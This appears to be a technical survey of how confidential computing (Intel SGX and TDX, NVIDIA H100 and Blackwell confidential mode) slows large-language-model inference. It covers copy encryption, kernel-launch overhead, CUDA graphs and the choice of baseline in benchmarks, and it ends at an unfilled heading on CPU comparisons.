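# The performance cost of running large models inside Intel SGX, Intel TDX and NVIDIA confidential GPUs

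## Trusted hardware, language models and how slowdown is measured

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that the machine's owner and its operating system cannot read or alter what runs there. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and NVIDIA has extended the idea to its data-centre GPUs. Running sensitive work inside a TEE is called confidential computing. For a large language model, it can protect the developer's weights and the users' prompts and answers. On an ordinary rented server, all of these are unencrypted in memory, where whoever runs the machine can read them.

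In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing reduced model performance by anywhere from under 1% to 39% on a single GPU. Most of the variation came from the serving software, particularly how it handles traffic between the processor and the GPU.

### What a TEE protects, and against whom

Disk encryption protects stored data and protocols such as TLS protect data on the network, but a program has to decrypt its data to compute on it. TEEs protect data during that computation. Intel's newer system, TDX, assumes an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the peripheral devices and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and who may have physical access to the server, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023). Data is unencrypted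 only inside the processor package. The processor encrypts each cache line before sending it to main memory, using a key that no other component holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's threat model adds an attacker who records or tampers with traffic on the PCIe link between processor and GPU, flashes the GPU's firmware or pulls the card out of its slot.

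Some attacks remain out of scope. The host can switch the machine off, so a TEE cannot guarantee availability. Intel's threat model excludes timing and power analysis, and NVIDIA's excludes attackers who can open the chip package and probe the memory inside. Tenants must also trust the manufacturer. Intel publishes the source code of the module that manages its confidential virtual machines, but Cheng and colleagues point out that tenants must trust that the version Intel signed matches the published one.

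Attestation lets a customer tell a genuine TEE from an imitation. At launch, the hardware computes a measurement, in effect a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs it with a key that chains back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and only then sends the prompts or the key that decrypts the weights. With a confidential GPU, the customer checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Attestation happens at start-up rather than for each token, so it does not affect tokens-per-second figures, and Asad and Grunseid did not time it.

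Cryptography can in principle protect data during computation without trusted hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but the slowdown can be far larger than even the worst measured on a modern TEE. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 ETH Zurich study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, reports that homomorphic encryption can be up to 10,000 times slower.

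### SGX, TDX and the confidential GPU

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single process inside a region of memory called an enclave. Programmers originally had to divide an application by hand into a trusted and an untrusted part. Most now avoid this by using a library operating system such as Gramine, a thin layer between the application and the host that intercepts system calls and handles entry to and exit from the enclave. Chrapek and colleagues name two sources of overhead. The processor encrypts enclave memory and checks its integrity, and each exit from the enclave, for instance to read a file, saves the enclave's state and invalidates the caches. Gramine can emulate some system calls without an exit, though a call it only partly implements may be very slow.

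Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine (a confidential VM). AMD's SEV-SNP does much the same. Ordinary Linux and AI software run inside a confidential VM without changes, and Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. However, customers have to trust an entire guest operating system, while with SGX they only have to trust a small library. The workload also has the usual overhead of virtualization, such as an extra layer of address translation on memory accesses.

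Intel's first release of TDX does not let devices access a confidential VM's protected memory. The VM has to exchange data with devices through shared memory, which TDX does not protect, so the software must encrypt whatever it puts there. This adds little work for a network card, since most network traffic is encrypted anyway. A GPU is harder to support because it needs unencrypted data to compute on.

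NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed to solve that problem, but it "cannot operate independently", as Gu and colleagues put it. The GPU driver runs on the processor, so the processor needs its own TEE, which must be a confidential VM rather than an SGX enclave. When the mode is on, the host cannot access the GPU's memory. Weights and activations are in plaintext inside that memory, and the arithmetic runs as usual. Each copy or command that passes between the confidential VM and the GPU (a crossing, for short) is protected, and bulk data goes through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer.

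An Intel processor applies the protection between its cores and main memory, while a confidential GPU applies it on its link to the rest of the system.

### From 128 megabytes to whole models

Running a large model inside a TEE was not practical when researchers first tried neural networks in SGX. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used processors that reserved at most 128 MB for enclaves. That holds about 64 million weights at two bytes each, or roughly 1% of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Even VGG16, a standard image classifier of the time, needed 550 MB. When a model exceeded the limit, the system had to move encrypted pages in and out of the protected area, which slowed it severely. Tramèr and Boneh put the throughput of an unprotected GPU at 50 or more times that of the enclave.

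Slalom split the network between the enclave and an untrusted GPU in the same machine. The GPU ran the linear layers, meaning matrix multiplications and convolutions, which make up nearly all the work in such a model. The enclave ran the rest, which in VGG16 took about 1.5% of the computing time on one processor thread. To hide an input x from the GPU, the enclave added a random vector r and sent x + r. Since a linear layer f satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), the enclave could recover f(x) by subtracting f(r), which it had computed in advance.

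The enclave also had to detect wrong results from the GPU, so Slalom used Freivalds' check. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The enclave draws a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs). This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing the product by the textbook method. If each entry of s can take k values, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/k, and repeating the check reduces it further.

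With checking alone, Slalom reached 6 to 20 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave, and 4 to 11 times when it also hid the inputs. Both are still well short of an unprotected GPU's throughput. A worse problem for model developers is that the GPU held the weights unencrypted, so the server's owner could read them. Slalom protected only the user's input and the correctness of the answer.

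Larger enclaves removed the need for the split on the processor side. According to Intel, the enclave page cache (EPC), the memory reserved for SGX, was at most 256 MB on server processors before the third-generation Xeon Scalable. The older encryption engine relied on a tree of integrity data in on-chip structures, which limited the size of the protected area. Intel switched to AES-XTS encryption, which needs no such tree, and raised the maximum to 512 GB per socket. It launched the new processors on April 6, 2021, with enclaves of up to 1 TB on two-socket servers (Intel, 2021). Some fifth-generation Xeons support only 64 or 128 GB, less than the 140 GB that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at two bytes per weight.

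TDX followed with the fourth-generation Xeon, which Intel introduced on January 10, 2023. TDX was first available through the clouds of Microsoft, Alibaba, Google and IBM (Intel, 2023). The same chips brought the Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), matrix multiplication units that speed up language models two- to sixfold, according to a figure cited by Chrapek and colleagues. TDX became generally available to server makers and cloud providers with the fifth generation, which Intel launched on December 14, 2023 (Intel, 2023).

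NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 as the first GPU with native confidential computing. It has 80 GB of memory, enough for about 40 billion weights at two bytes each if nothing else needed the space. NVIDIA opened early access to the software in July 2023 and made the confidential mode generally available for single GPUs in a release it dates to April 25, 2024. Microsoft's Azure cloud began general sales of confidential VMs with H100s and AMD host processors on September 24, 2024, as Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability*. A later NVIDIA release covers servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. A whole model, including its weights, could now stay inside the protected boundary on GPUs built for confidential computing.

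### How a model generates text, and where the time goes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the entire prompt at once. In decode it produces the answer one token at a time, and every step depends on the token before it. To avoid recomputing the past at each step, the server stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of this cache for one sequence at 16-bit precision:

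2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2 bytes

The key-value cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each token, in every layer and for every key-value head. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so at 2 bytes per number each token adds about 0.33 MB, and a 32,000-token conversation takes up more than 10 GB.

Servers process several requests together, and the number of sequences in a step is the batch size. Batching improves throughput by raising arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the H100 were about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations and 3 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 330 operations per byte. Calculating speed limits work above that intensity, while memory bandwidth limits work below it and leaves the arithmetic units idle part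 of the time.

Decode's arithmetic intensity falls far below it. Each weight occupies two bytes and requires one multiplication and one addition per sequence, so with short contexts the intensity is about equal to the batch size, or 8 operations per byte at batch size 8. Prefill uses each weight for every token of the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt raises the intensity to about 1,000 operations per byte. *EcoServe* (2025) states the general rule that prefill intensity depends on prompt length and batch size, while decode intensity depends mainly on batch size.

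The rule for decode stops holding when contexts are long. All sequences in a batch share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to batch size. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) shows that, in the limit of long context, batch size cancels out of the formula for arithmetic intensity. For Llama 3 70B, where eight query heads share each key-value head, the intensity settles at 8 operations per byte with a 16-bit cache, however many users the server handles. The calculation for an H100 puts decode between six and more than two hundred times below the point where computation would become the limit.

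During decode, a CPU spends its time reading weights and the KV cache from main memory, and SGX and TDX encrypt that path. Some slowdown is therefore likely at every step, with a larger one wherever memory access is already slow. A GPU reads its own memory in plaintext, so limited memory bandwidth does not by itself make confidential mode much slower. The overhead comes instead from sending the GPU the prompt and the commands that tell it what to run next, and from returning the tokens.

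Many of these crossings recur at every decode step and take about the same time however long the step is. If an unprotected step takes time t and the protection adds a fixed time c, the server loses a fraction c / (t + c) of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, at batch 8 on one B200 GPU with the serving program vLLM. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so c was 2.28 milliseconds and the loss was about a third. If the same 2.28 milliseconds were added to a 20-millisecond step, the loss would be about 10%. Larger models, larger batches and longer contexts all lengthen the step, which is one reason benchmarks of small models at low load tend to show large slowdowns.

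The formula holds only for fixed overhead. Encrypting data that moves between GPUs, by contrast, adds time for every byte, so a longer step that moves more bytes has more overhead.

### Loss, latency and slowdown

The vLLM run also shows how one result can yield several different headlines. Throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all users, was 1,772 with protection off and 1,179 with it on. The throughput loss is the difference divided by the unprotected figure:

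(1,772 − 1,179) / 1,772 = 33%

The slowdown factor is the ratio of the two throughputs, 1,772 / 1,179 = 1.50. Latency rises by 2.28 milliseconds per step, or about 50%. The same slowdown can also be accurately reported as a 33% drop in throughput.

A slowdown factor of s is a throughput loss of 1 − 1/s. For small slowdowns, added latency and throughput loss are nearly equal, so a factor of 1.05 is 5% added latency and a 4.8% throughput loss. The gap widens as the slowdown grows, and running twice as slow is a 50% throughput loss, while running ten times as slow is a 90% loss. Only added latency can exceed 100%. Papers are not always consistent about which measure they mean. Asad and Grunseid use the label "CC tax" for a ratio of 1.50 in one table and for a throughput loss of 34.4% in another, although the two figures describe nearly the same slowdown.

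Latency is measured as time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT). TTFT is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token, most of which is prefill. TPOT is the average gap between tokens after that, and reflects decode. Either can increase while the other holds steady, so a single percentage for latency is hard to interpret unless the phase is given. Averages can also hide rare slow tokens. Chrapek and colleagues excluded about 0.64% of their samples from their latency plots as outliers, and attributed the noise to variability in memory encryption.

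### Slower than what?

The choice of baseline can change the measured slowdown as much as the hardware does. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on one socket of an Intel server in four ways: directly on the machine ("bare metal"), in an ordinary VM, in a TDX VM, and in SGX through Gramine. They measured throughput and latency at two numerical precisions.

| Configuration | Compared with | Overhead |
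|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM | Bare metal | 1.82–5.38% |
| SGX with Gramine | Bare metal | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX | Bare metal | 5.51–10.68% |
| TDX | Ordinary VM | 3.02–7.01% |

TDX looks clearly worse than SGX when its slowdown is measured against bare metal, but about the same when measured against an ordinary VM, because much of the difference comes from virtualization rather than security. Most cloud customers already rent VMs, so the last row is the relevant one for them. The row above is relevant to a hospital that has its own servers and no other reason to virtualize.

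GPU studies face a similar choice of baseline, but the VM and the GPU each have their own protection. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared an ordinary VM with the GPU's confidential mode off against a TDX VM with it on, using the same server, disks and GPUs. Their figures therefore include the slowdown from both protections. Using a confidential VM in both runs and changing only the GPU setting would isolate the GPU's share. That would help find causes, but it would understate the total slowdown a customer sees when moving from an unprotected server to a protected one. A bare-metal baseline would overstate the slowdown from security because it would also count the overhead of virtualization.

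Even with a well-chosen baseline, measurements need repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid estimated the noise in their single passes on an eight-GPU model at about two percentage points either way, as large as some of the losses being measured, and several of their protected runs were slightly faster than the unprotected ones. They also found that earlier jobs could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state. One early test showed a 16% loss on a workload that lost 2% after a clean reboot. Confidential mode restricts the usual GPU timers to prevent timing leaks, and they can return negative durations, so Asad and Grunseid timed their runs by wall clock or with a separate register on the GPU.

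## Microbenchmarks: copies, commands and computation on a confidential GPU

A microbenchmark times one operation, such as a copy or a matrix multiplication. Timing operations separately shows which ones slow down on a confidential GPU, before a serving program mixes them together. Asad and Grunseid ran such tests on their B200 server, and three other groups have run them on different hardware. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, tested an H100 at the University of Virginia. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300, an H200 and an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300s and H200s. Yin and Wang work at Phala, and Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil.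 Both companies sell confidential hosting. Most of Phala's B300 figures come from single runs, so differences of a percent or two mean little.

### One copy, from the VM to the GPU

Suppose a server has to send a prompt to the GPU. Normally the GPU fetches it from main memory by direct memory access (DMA), and no processor core has to handle the data. TDX rules this out for a confidential VM. Gu and colleagues studied what happens instead on an H100, by adding tracing code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting the closed driver's calls to the encryption library. Their account agrees with that of Yang and colleagues on the main steps:

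1. A processor core encrypts the prompt with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces a tag for detecting tampering.
2. The core writes the encrypted data to the bounce buffer, in memory that the host can read.
3. One of the GPU's copy engines, which are units that only move data, fetches it across the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and stores it in the GPU's protected memory.

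Results come back through the same steps in reverse. At start-up the driver and the GPU agree on a secret and derive keys from it. An H100 has eight logical copy engines with four keys each, one for each combination of direction and privilege level. The driver and the GPU both advance a counter with every transfer, so the check fails if the host resends an old message.

The GPU has dedicated AES circuits for its half of this work, while the CPU runs the cipher in software on an ordinary core, using special AES instructions. Asad and Grunseid confirmed this by probing the decryption function of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while copying 8.25 GiB back from the GPU. The probe recorded 17,505 calls of about 517 KB each, which they say matches the size of one bounce buffer.

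Accounts differ on which buffer this is. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB, Linux's general-purpose bounce buffer, as an example of what a confidential GPU uses. Asad and Grunseid traced SWIOTLB and saw activity only for the VM's virtual disk and network card, never for the GPU, so they concluded that NVIDIA's driver manages its own buffers. A call trace from Yang and colleagues is consistent with that, since it shows the driver allocating memory and converting it from private to shared. The SWIOTLB trace is the better evidence, at least for the driver version on that B200, and it implies that enlarging SWIOTLB would not speed up GPU copies.

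### One kernel launch

A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and a kernel launch is the CPU's command to run it. One decode step can involve hundreds of launches. Each launch carries the function's arguments, a short block of settings, and an entry in a command queue. This data is small, but confidential mode has to protect it too.

NVIDIA's software for launching kernels is closed, so Gu and colleagues could not observe this path directly. Their "reasoned speculation" is that the driver encrypts the arguments and settings and leaves them in a bounce buffer. A security processor on the GPU would then fetch, check and decrypt them just before the kernel runs.

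They did trace a related path in an open-source driver, which moves memory pages between the processor and GPU. There, a fixed command already stored in the GPU's protected memory decrypts a newly written command. The new command then decrypts the work and starts it, and a paired channel resets the sequence for the next job. If ordinary launches work similarly, each one takes several extra steps, however little work it contains.

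Asad and Grunseid attribute slow launches to an encrypted channel between the driver and the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. That fits poorly with Gu and colleagues' finding that this processor communicates only with the part of the driver in the operating system kernel. They also found that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, handles launches almost entirely outside that part of the driver.

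On the H100, Yang and colleagues attribute most of the extra launch time to hypercalls, which are requests from the VM to the hypervisor. TDX slows these down by routing them through its own management module. The group profiled a launch call and found about 52 levels of nested function calls in confidential mode, against about 37 without it. The added calls included memory allocation and hypercalls. They also found that the first launch of a new kernel takes much longer than later ones, so the trace may show set-up work that most launches in a long-running server would skip. None of these groups traced a routine launch from end to end, so the launch time is much better established than its cause.

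### Computation and GPU memory

Once the data and commands have arrived, the GPU computes at almost exactly its normal speed. Yin and Wang measured the following on one B300:

| Test | Off | On | On ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 1,573.7 trillion operations/s | 1,569.8 trillion operations/s | 0.998 |
| 96,000 multiplications in a chain | 7,029 ms | 7,038 ms | 1.0012 |
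| Reading and writing GPU memory | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 0.912 |
| Copying to the GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 0.203 |
| Copying from the GPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 0.211 |

The chain of multiplications is the most informative of these. A single command started all 96,000 multiplications, and the processor and GPU did not communicate again until the end. Confidential mode added about eight milliseconds to seven seconds of continuous work on 6.4 GB of weights. Yang and colleagues found that kernels on the H100 took 0.48% longer on average across several dozen benchmark programs.

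The memory test looks like an exception, with a loss of almost 9%. Yin and Wang call the drop modest and do not explain it. Slow launches alone could account for it if the test launched every pass separately. The test used a 1 GiB block, and at the two measured speeds a pass over it would take about 340 and 373 microseconds. The 33-microsecond difference is similar to the launch penalties measured on Blackwell GPUs.

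Unified virtual memory is an exception. The processor and GPU share one address space, and pages of data move to whichever needs them, so a running kernel may have to wait while pages cross the encrypted link. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using unified memory in confidential mode were on average 189 times slower than unprotected kernels whose data had been copied in beforehand. Without confidential mode, unified memory was about 5 times slower than copying first.

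GPU memory keeps its speed because the hardware protects it with access control instead of encryption. Gu and colleagues describe a firewall that blocks the host from the protected region, which covers most of the GPU's memory. The firewall also hides most of the control registers. When they scanned the H100's register space from the host, 7.94% of locations returned a nonzero value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. Once the GPU's compute units have touched anything inside the protected region, they cannot reach memory outside it.

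Yang and colleagues explain that the threat model can leave out attackers who probe the GPU's memory chips because the chips are stacked inside the same package as the GPU, with connections too small to tap in practice. Intel encrypts main memory because it comes in removable modules.

Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid list it among the places where data stays encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues agree that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, but write that the B100, an early Blackwell model, adds memory encryption, though they had no access to a B100 in confidential mode. Two papers that used Blackwell GPUs, one by Yin and Wang and one by Verma and Drean, say the memory is unencrypted. Speed tests cannot settle this, because a fast enough hardware cipher would barely affect the results. The H100's use of access control to protect memory is well documented,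 and Blackwell more likely relies on access control too, but the detailed architectural evidence from Gu and colleagues covers only the H100.

Confidential mode also uses a little GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that the driver reserves 700 MB of the about 183 GB on a B200, regardless of the workload. Serving programs usually give the KV cache a fixed share of free memory, so the cache shrinks slightly.

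### Copy bandwidth

Confidential mode reduces raw speed most when copying data. Bandwidth to the GPU fell by 80% on the B300 and by a similar proportion on the H200, from 55.3 to 10.0 GB/s. The RTX Pro 6000 reached 11.5 to 11.7 GB/s in confidential mode. Yin and Wang point out that such different GPUs reach nearly the same speed, so the limit must lie in the secure copy path and not in the GPU itself.

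Encryption on a single processor core accounts for much of the slowdown in copies. On both servers tested, copies ran somewhat slower than one core could encrypt. Yang and colleagues measured copies at 3.03 GB/s on an H100 and encryption at 3.36 GB/s on one core of their Xeon. On a B200 server, Asad and Grunseid measured copies at about 10 GB/s and put the ceiling for one core at 13.9 GB/s. Yang and colleagues had fixed their processor at 2.1 GHz to get stable results, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fourfold difference between the two cores.

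Adding processor threads does not speed up copies to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread, the same speed with four, 7.8 GB/s with eight and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They concluded that only adding GPUs can increase encrypted traffic.

Yin and Wang found that copies also speed up when they are spread across several CUDA contexts. A context is a separate workspace on the GPU with its own memory and channels. Within a context, a program can divide its work into streams, which are queues whose copies and computations can normally overlap. On the RTX Pro 6000, extra streams within one context left the speed at about 5 GB/s, while 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB/s. On the B300, several processes running at once, each with its own context, reached 62% of normal bandwidth to the GPU and 70% in the other direction. The B200 test could not have detected this effect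 because all its threads shared one context.

The starting speed of 5 GB/s is less than half that measured on the same card in the other single-context test, and Yin and Wang do not explain the discrepancy. The difference between streams and contexts is large enough to hold despite it, but the exact speeds are uncertain. Contexts are also slow to create, and the GPU supports only a limited number, so they are better suited to bulk jobs such as loading a model than to the small copies in each decode step.

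Yin and Wang also tested how much the cipher affects bandwidth by disabling processor instructions in the VM's copy of OpenSSL. Without the basic AES instructions and the one that helps compute tags, combined bandwidth in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which shows that the copies go through software encryption. When they disabled only the newer versions of those instructions, which process several blocks of data at once, bandwidth fell by 3.4%.

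They conclude from this that cipher speed is not the limit, but this may hold only when many contexts run together. A single context on the B300 carried about 23 GB/s in both directions combined, well below 40.4 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption occupied about 77% of a core during large copies in one context, so cipher speed is probably the main limit for a program with one context.

### Pinned memory

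Programmers normally speed up GPU copies by using pinned memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed physical location so that the GPU can read it directly. Ordinary (pageable) memory is normally slower because it needs an extra copy first. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode made pinned memory slower than pageable memory on the B300. Copy speed fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s with pinned memory, but only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s with pageable memory.

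They suggest that software encryption slows pinned memory down, but pageable memory goes through the same encryption and still reaches 15 GB/s, so there must be another cause. Their best guess is that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned-memory path for confidential mode.

Yang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Since the GPU cannot fetch private memory directly, pinned memory cannot work as intended, and they believe NVIDIA's software replaces it with the page-by-page mechanism of unified virtual memory. Their evidence is that NVIDIA's profiler labels some of these copies "Managed", its term for unified memory. Across their benchmark programs, copying took 5.8 times as long on average in confidential mode, and 19.7 times as long in the worst case. On their H100, though, pinned and pageable memory ended up at nearly the same speed. Pinned memory therefore loses its usual advantage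 on both Hopper and Blackwell, but it is less clear that it is always slower than pageable memory.

Reported speeds for pinned memory also vary widely on similar hardware. Asad and Grunseid give about 10 GB/s for copies to the GPU in their main tests but 3.5 GB/s in a later passage, without explaining the difference. Tinfoil reports a similarly wide range, from 4 to 11 GB/s. It is safer to measure the speed on the machine in question than to plan around a published figure.

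### The fixed cost of a small copy

For small copies, bandwidth hardly matters. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of copies of different sizes in confidential mode, and dividing each size by its speed gives the approximate time per copy:

| Size | Speed | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs |
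| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7,000 µs |

These times roughly fit a fixed 30 microseconds plus 0.1 nanoseconds per byte. A 64 KB copy takes only about a tenth longer than a 4 KB copy.

Published figures for the fixed overhead range from 3 to 330 microseconds because they refer to different things. Asad and Grunseid give 3 to 6 microseconds for the encryption step alone and write that it takes up most of the time in small copies. But at the speeds they report, a 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds, and encryption is only a small part of that.

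Yin and Wang timed 32-byte copies from the GPU from start to finish. Each took about 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 without it. When the copies were spread over sixteen streams, the time fell to 13 microseconds without confidential mode but only to 39 with it. On the H200, the time in confidential mode also barely changed, from 35 microseconds on one stream to 34 on sixteen. Small copies in the same context therefore seem to run one at a time in confidential mode.

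The 330-microsecond figure also comes from Yin and Wang, who describe it as a delay on every crossing. But their own 32-byte copies finish in 40 microseconds, so not every crossing can take that long. They inferred the figure from timings inside the VM and from profiles of a serving program, where the slow copies first allocated new pinned memory. Yang and colleagues found that allocating pinned memory takes 5.7 times as long in confidential mode, so the 330 microseconds probably includes allocation. For a copy between existing buffers, 30 to 40 microseconds is the better estimate.

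A decode step returns only a few hundred bytes of new tokens, and one 40-microsecond copy is under 1% of a 4.5-millisecond step. The copy can slow decoding more if the serving program has to stop and wait for it.

### Launch times

Launches are also several times slower on Blackwell:

| GPU | Operation | Off | On | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | One launch | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6× |
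| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Synchronization only | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs | 1.0× |
| B300, Verma and Drean | One launch in a continuous series | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5× |
| B300, Verma and Drean | One launch, then waiting for its result | 14 µs | 55 µs | 3.9× |

Synchronization means waiting until the GPU signals that its work is done. This wait was no longer in confidential mode, so the 12 microseconds added on the B200 come from the launch.

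Kernel launches slow down less on Hopper GPUs. Verma and Drean report slowdowns of about 2.0 and 2.6 times for the two kinds of launch they timed. Yang and colleagues found an average slowdown of 1.42 times on the H100. Their maximum was 5.31 times, in a program that launched only ten kernels, so the slow first launches had a large effect on the result.

Launch time also depends on the number of GPUs in the VM. When Asad and Grunseid repeated the test in a VM with eight B200s, a launch took about 31 microseconds, twice as long as with one. Verma and Drean saw a similar doubling on the B300 as soon as they went from one GPU to two. Hopper had no such jump. They cannot explain the doubling, though they observed that most of the launch overhead came from set-up before encryption rather than encryption itself.

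According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, launch latency often affects inference more than reduced copy bandwidth does. That is plausible for a model whose weights and KV cache stay on the GPU, because each decode step moves very little data between the CPU and GPU but still requires the CPU to send commands.

A slow launch adds no delay as long as the GPU has other work to do. The processor usually issues commands ahead of time, so the next launch can proceed while the current kernel runs. Yang and colleagues found that this overlap hid most of the added launch time in programs with long-running kernels, but not in programs with many short ones, including one that launched the same kernel 254 times in a loop. Decode on a small model is more like the programs with short kernels, since each kernel has relatively few weights to read.

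### CUDA graphs

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU work that the processor can replay with a single command. Without a graph, the processor launches every kernel separately, which is called eager mode. Graphs speed up decode on any GPU, but they save more time when each launch is slow.

Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with a synthetic decode step written directly in CUDA, without any serving software. It has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications, an output layer and a small copy back to the processor, for about 181 launches per step. They ran it at batch size 8:

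| Method | Off | On | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41× |
| One graph for the whole step | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04× |

Confidential mode adds 3,714 microseconds when the processor launches each kernel itself, but only 89 microseconds when it sends one command. The GPU does the same arithmetic in both cases, which is strong evidence that the interaction with the processor causes the slowdown.

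Real serving programs gain less from graphs because they rarely capture a whole step in one graph. The version of vLLM in these tests splits its graph at every attention layer and issues further commands between the pieces. The vLLM run on the B200 lost 33% of its throughput with graphs and 48% in eager mode. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's decode overhead. Eager mode is much slower even without protection, at 246 tokens per second against 1,772 with graphs.

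Combining kernels into larger ones also reduces the number of launches, but Yang and colleagues got the best result by merging only some of them. As they merged a fixed amount of work into fewer kernels, the average launch became slower, because the slow first launch made up more of the total. First launches matter less on a server that replays the same work millions of times.

### Does the number of launches explain vLLM's slowdown?

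Asad and Grunseid propose a simple formula for the time that confidential mode adds to each decode step:

added time = launches per step × 12 µs

They apply it to the vLLM run on the B200, where an unprotected step took 4.51 milliseconds. They put the number of launches at about 185:

185 × 12 µs = 2.22 ms

4.51 ms + 2.22 ms = 6.73 ms

The step's measured time in confidential mode was 6.79 milliseconds, so the prediction was within 1%. Asad and Grunseid write that their synthetic test predicted the penalty "to the submission".

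The paper states that vLLM's split graph issues about 185 commands per step, but it shows no trace or independent count from vLLM. It then divides the measured slowdown of 2.28 milliseconds by 12 microseconds and gets about 185 again. This calculation would give a matching number for any slowdown, so it cannot confirm the first figure. The figure is also very close to the 181 launches in the synthetic step, which uses a different model and runs without graphs.

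The synthetic step does not fit the formula well either. At 12 microseconds each, 181 launches should add about 2,170 microseconds in eager mode, but they added 3,714 microseconds, or 20.5 per launch. At that rate, 185 launches in vLLM would add 3.8 milliseconds and the step would take 8.3 milliseconds, well above the measured 6.79.

A smaller test by the same authors agrees better with the 15.7 microseconds they measured for a launch in confidential mode. Each step ran eight kernels and a final token selection, and took 172.6 microseconds in eager mode and 45.2 with a graph. The graph replaced nine launches with one, saving 15.9 microseconds for each of the eight launches removed. The measured launch time therefore applies in a short loop, but the time per launch seems to depend on what else is happening.

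Counting the launches in vLLM would test the model properly, and the eager-mode run would provide a second check. If that run also used batch size 8, confidential mode added about 30 milliseconds to each step, which would require roughly 2,500 launches at 12 microseconds each.

Yin and Wang reject launches as the cause of the slowdown they saw in vLLM on a B300. They report that eager-mode tests slowed down equally with confidential mode on and off, and they attribute the loss to small copies. Their model was larger and their vLLM version may have differed, so both groups could be right about their own systems. Some of the 2.28 milliseconds on the B200 may also have come from copies. The formula helps explain why fewer launches help, but a close match in one run is weak evidence that launches were the whole cause.

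### Why timers and profilers work differently

Some of these questions remain open because NVIDIA restricts profilers and timers in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues showed the risk of timing leaks by measuring 4,394 encrypted transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer with only a clock could learn something about their size. Profilers pose a more direct risk because they export details of the GPU's activity.

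In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still starts but turns off its GPU tracing. Asad and Grunseid could trace system calls on the CPU, which shows when the driver sends a command but not what the GPU does with it.

Researchers who need more detailed measurements can switch the GPU to a developer mode. Yang and colleagues did this to read performance counters, so their launch times may differ somewhat from those on a production system. Asad and Grunseid used a debug mode to trace individual launches and found that it added overhead. They measured throughput in separate runs, but the 15.7-microsecond launch time may be slightly too high if it came from a debug run.

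The restrictions can also slow a model down. Many serving libraries include an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When the usual timers return meaningless values, the autotuner may keep a slow version. NVIDIA describes a fix in FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, which now reads a global clock on the GPU instead. Without that fix, the measured overhead of encryption can include time lost to a badly chosen kernel.

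## Controlled comparisons on CPUs: language models inside SGX and TDX

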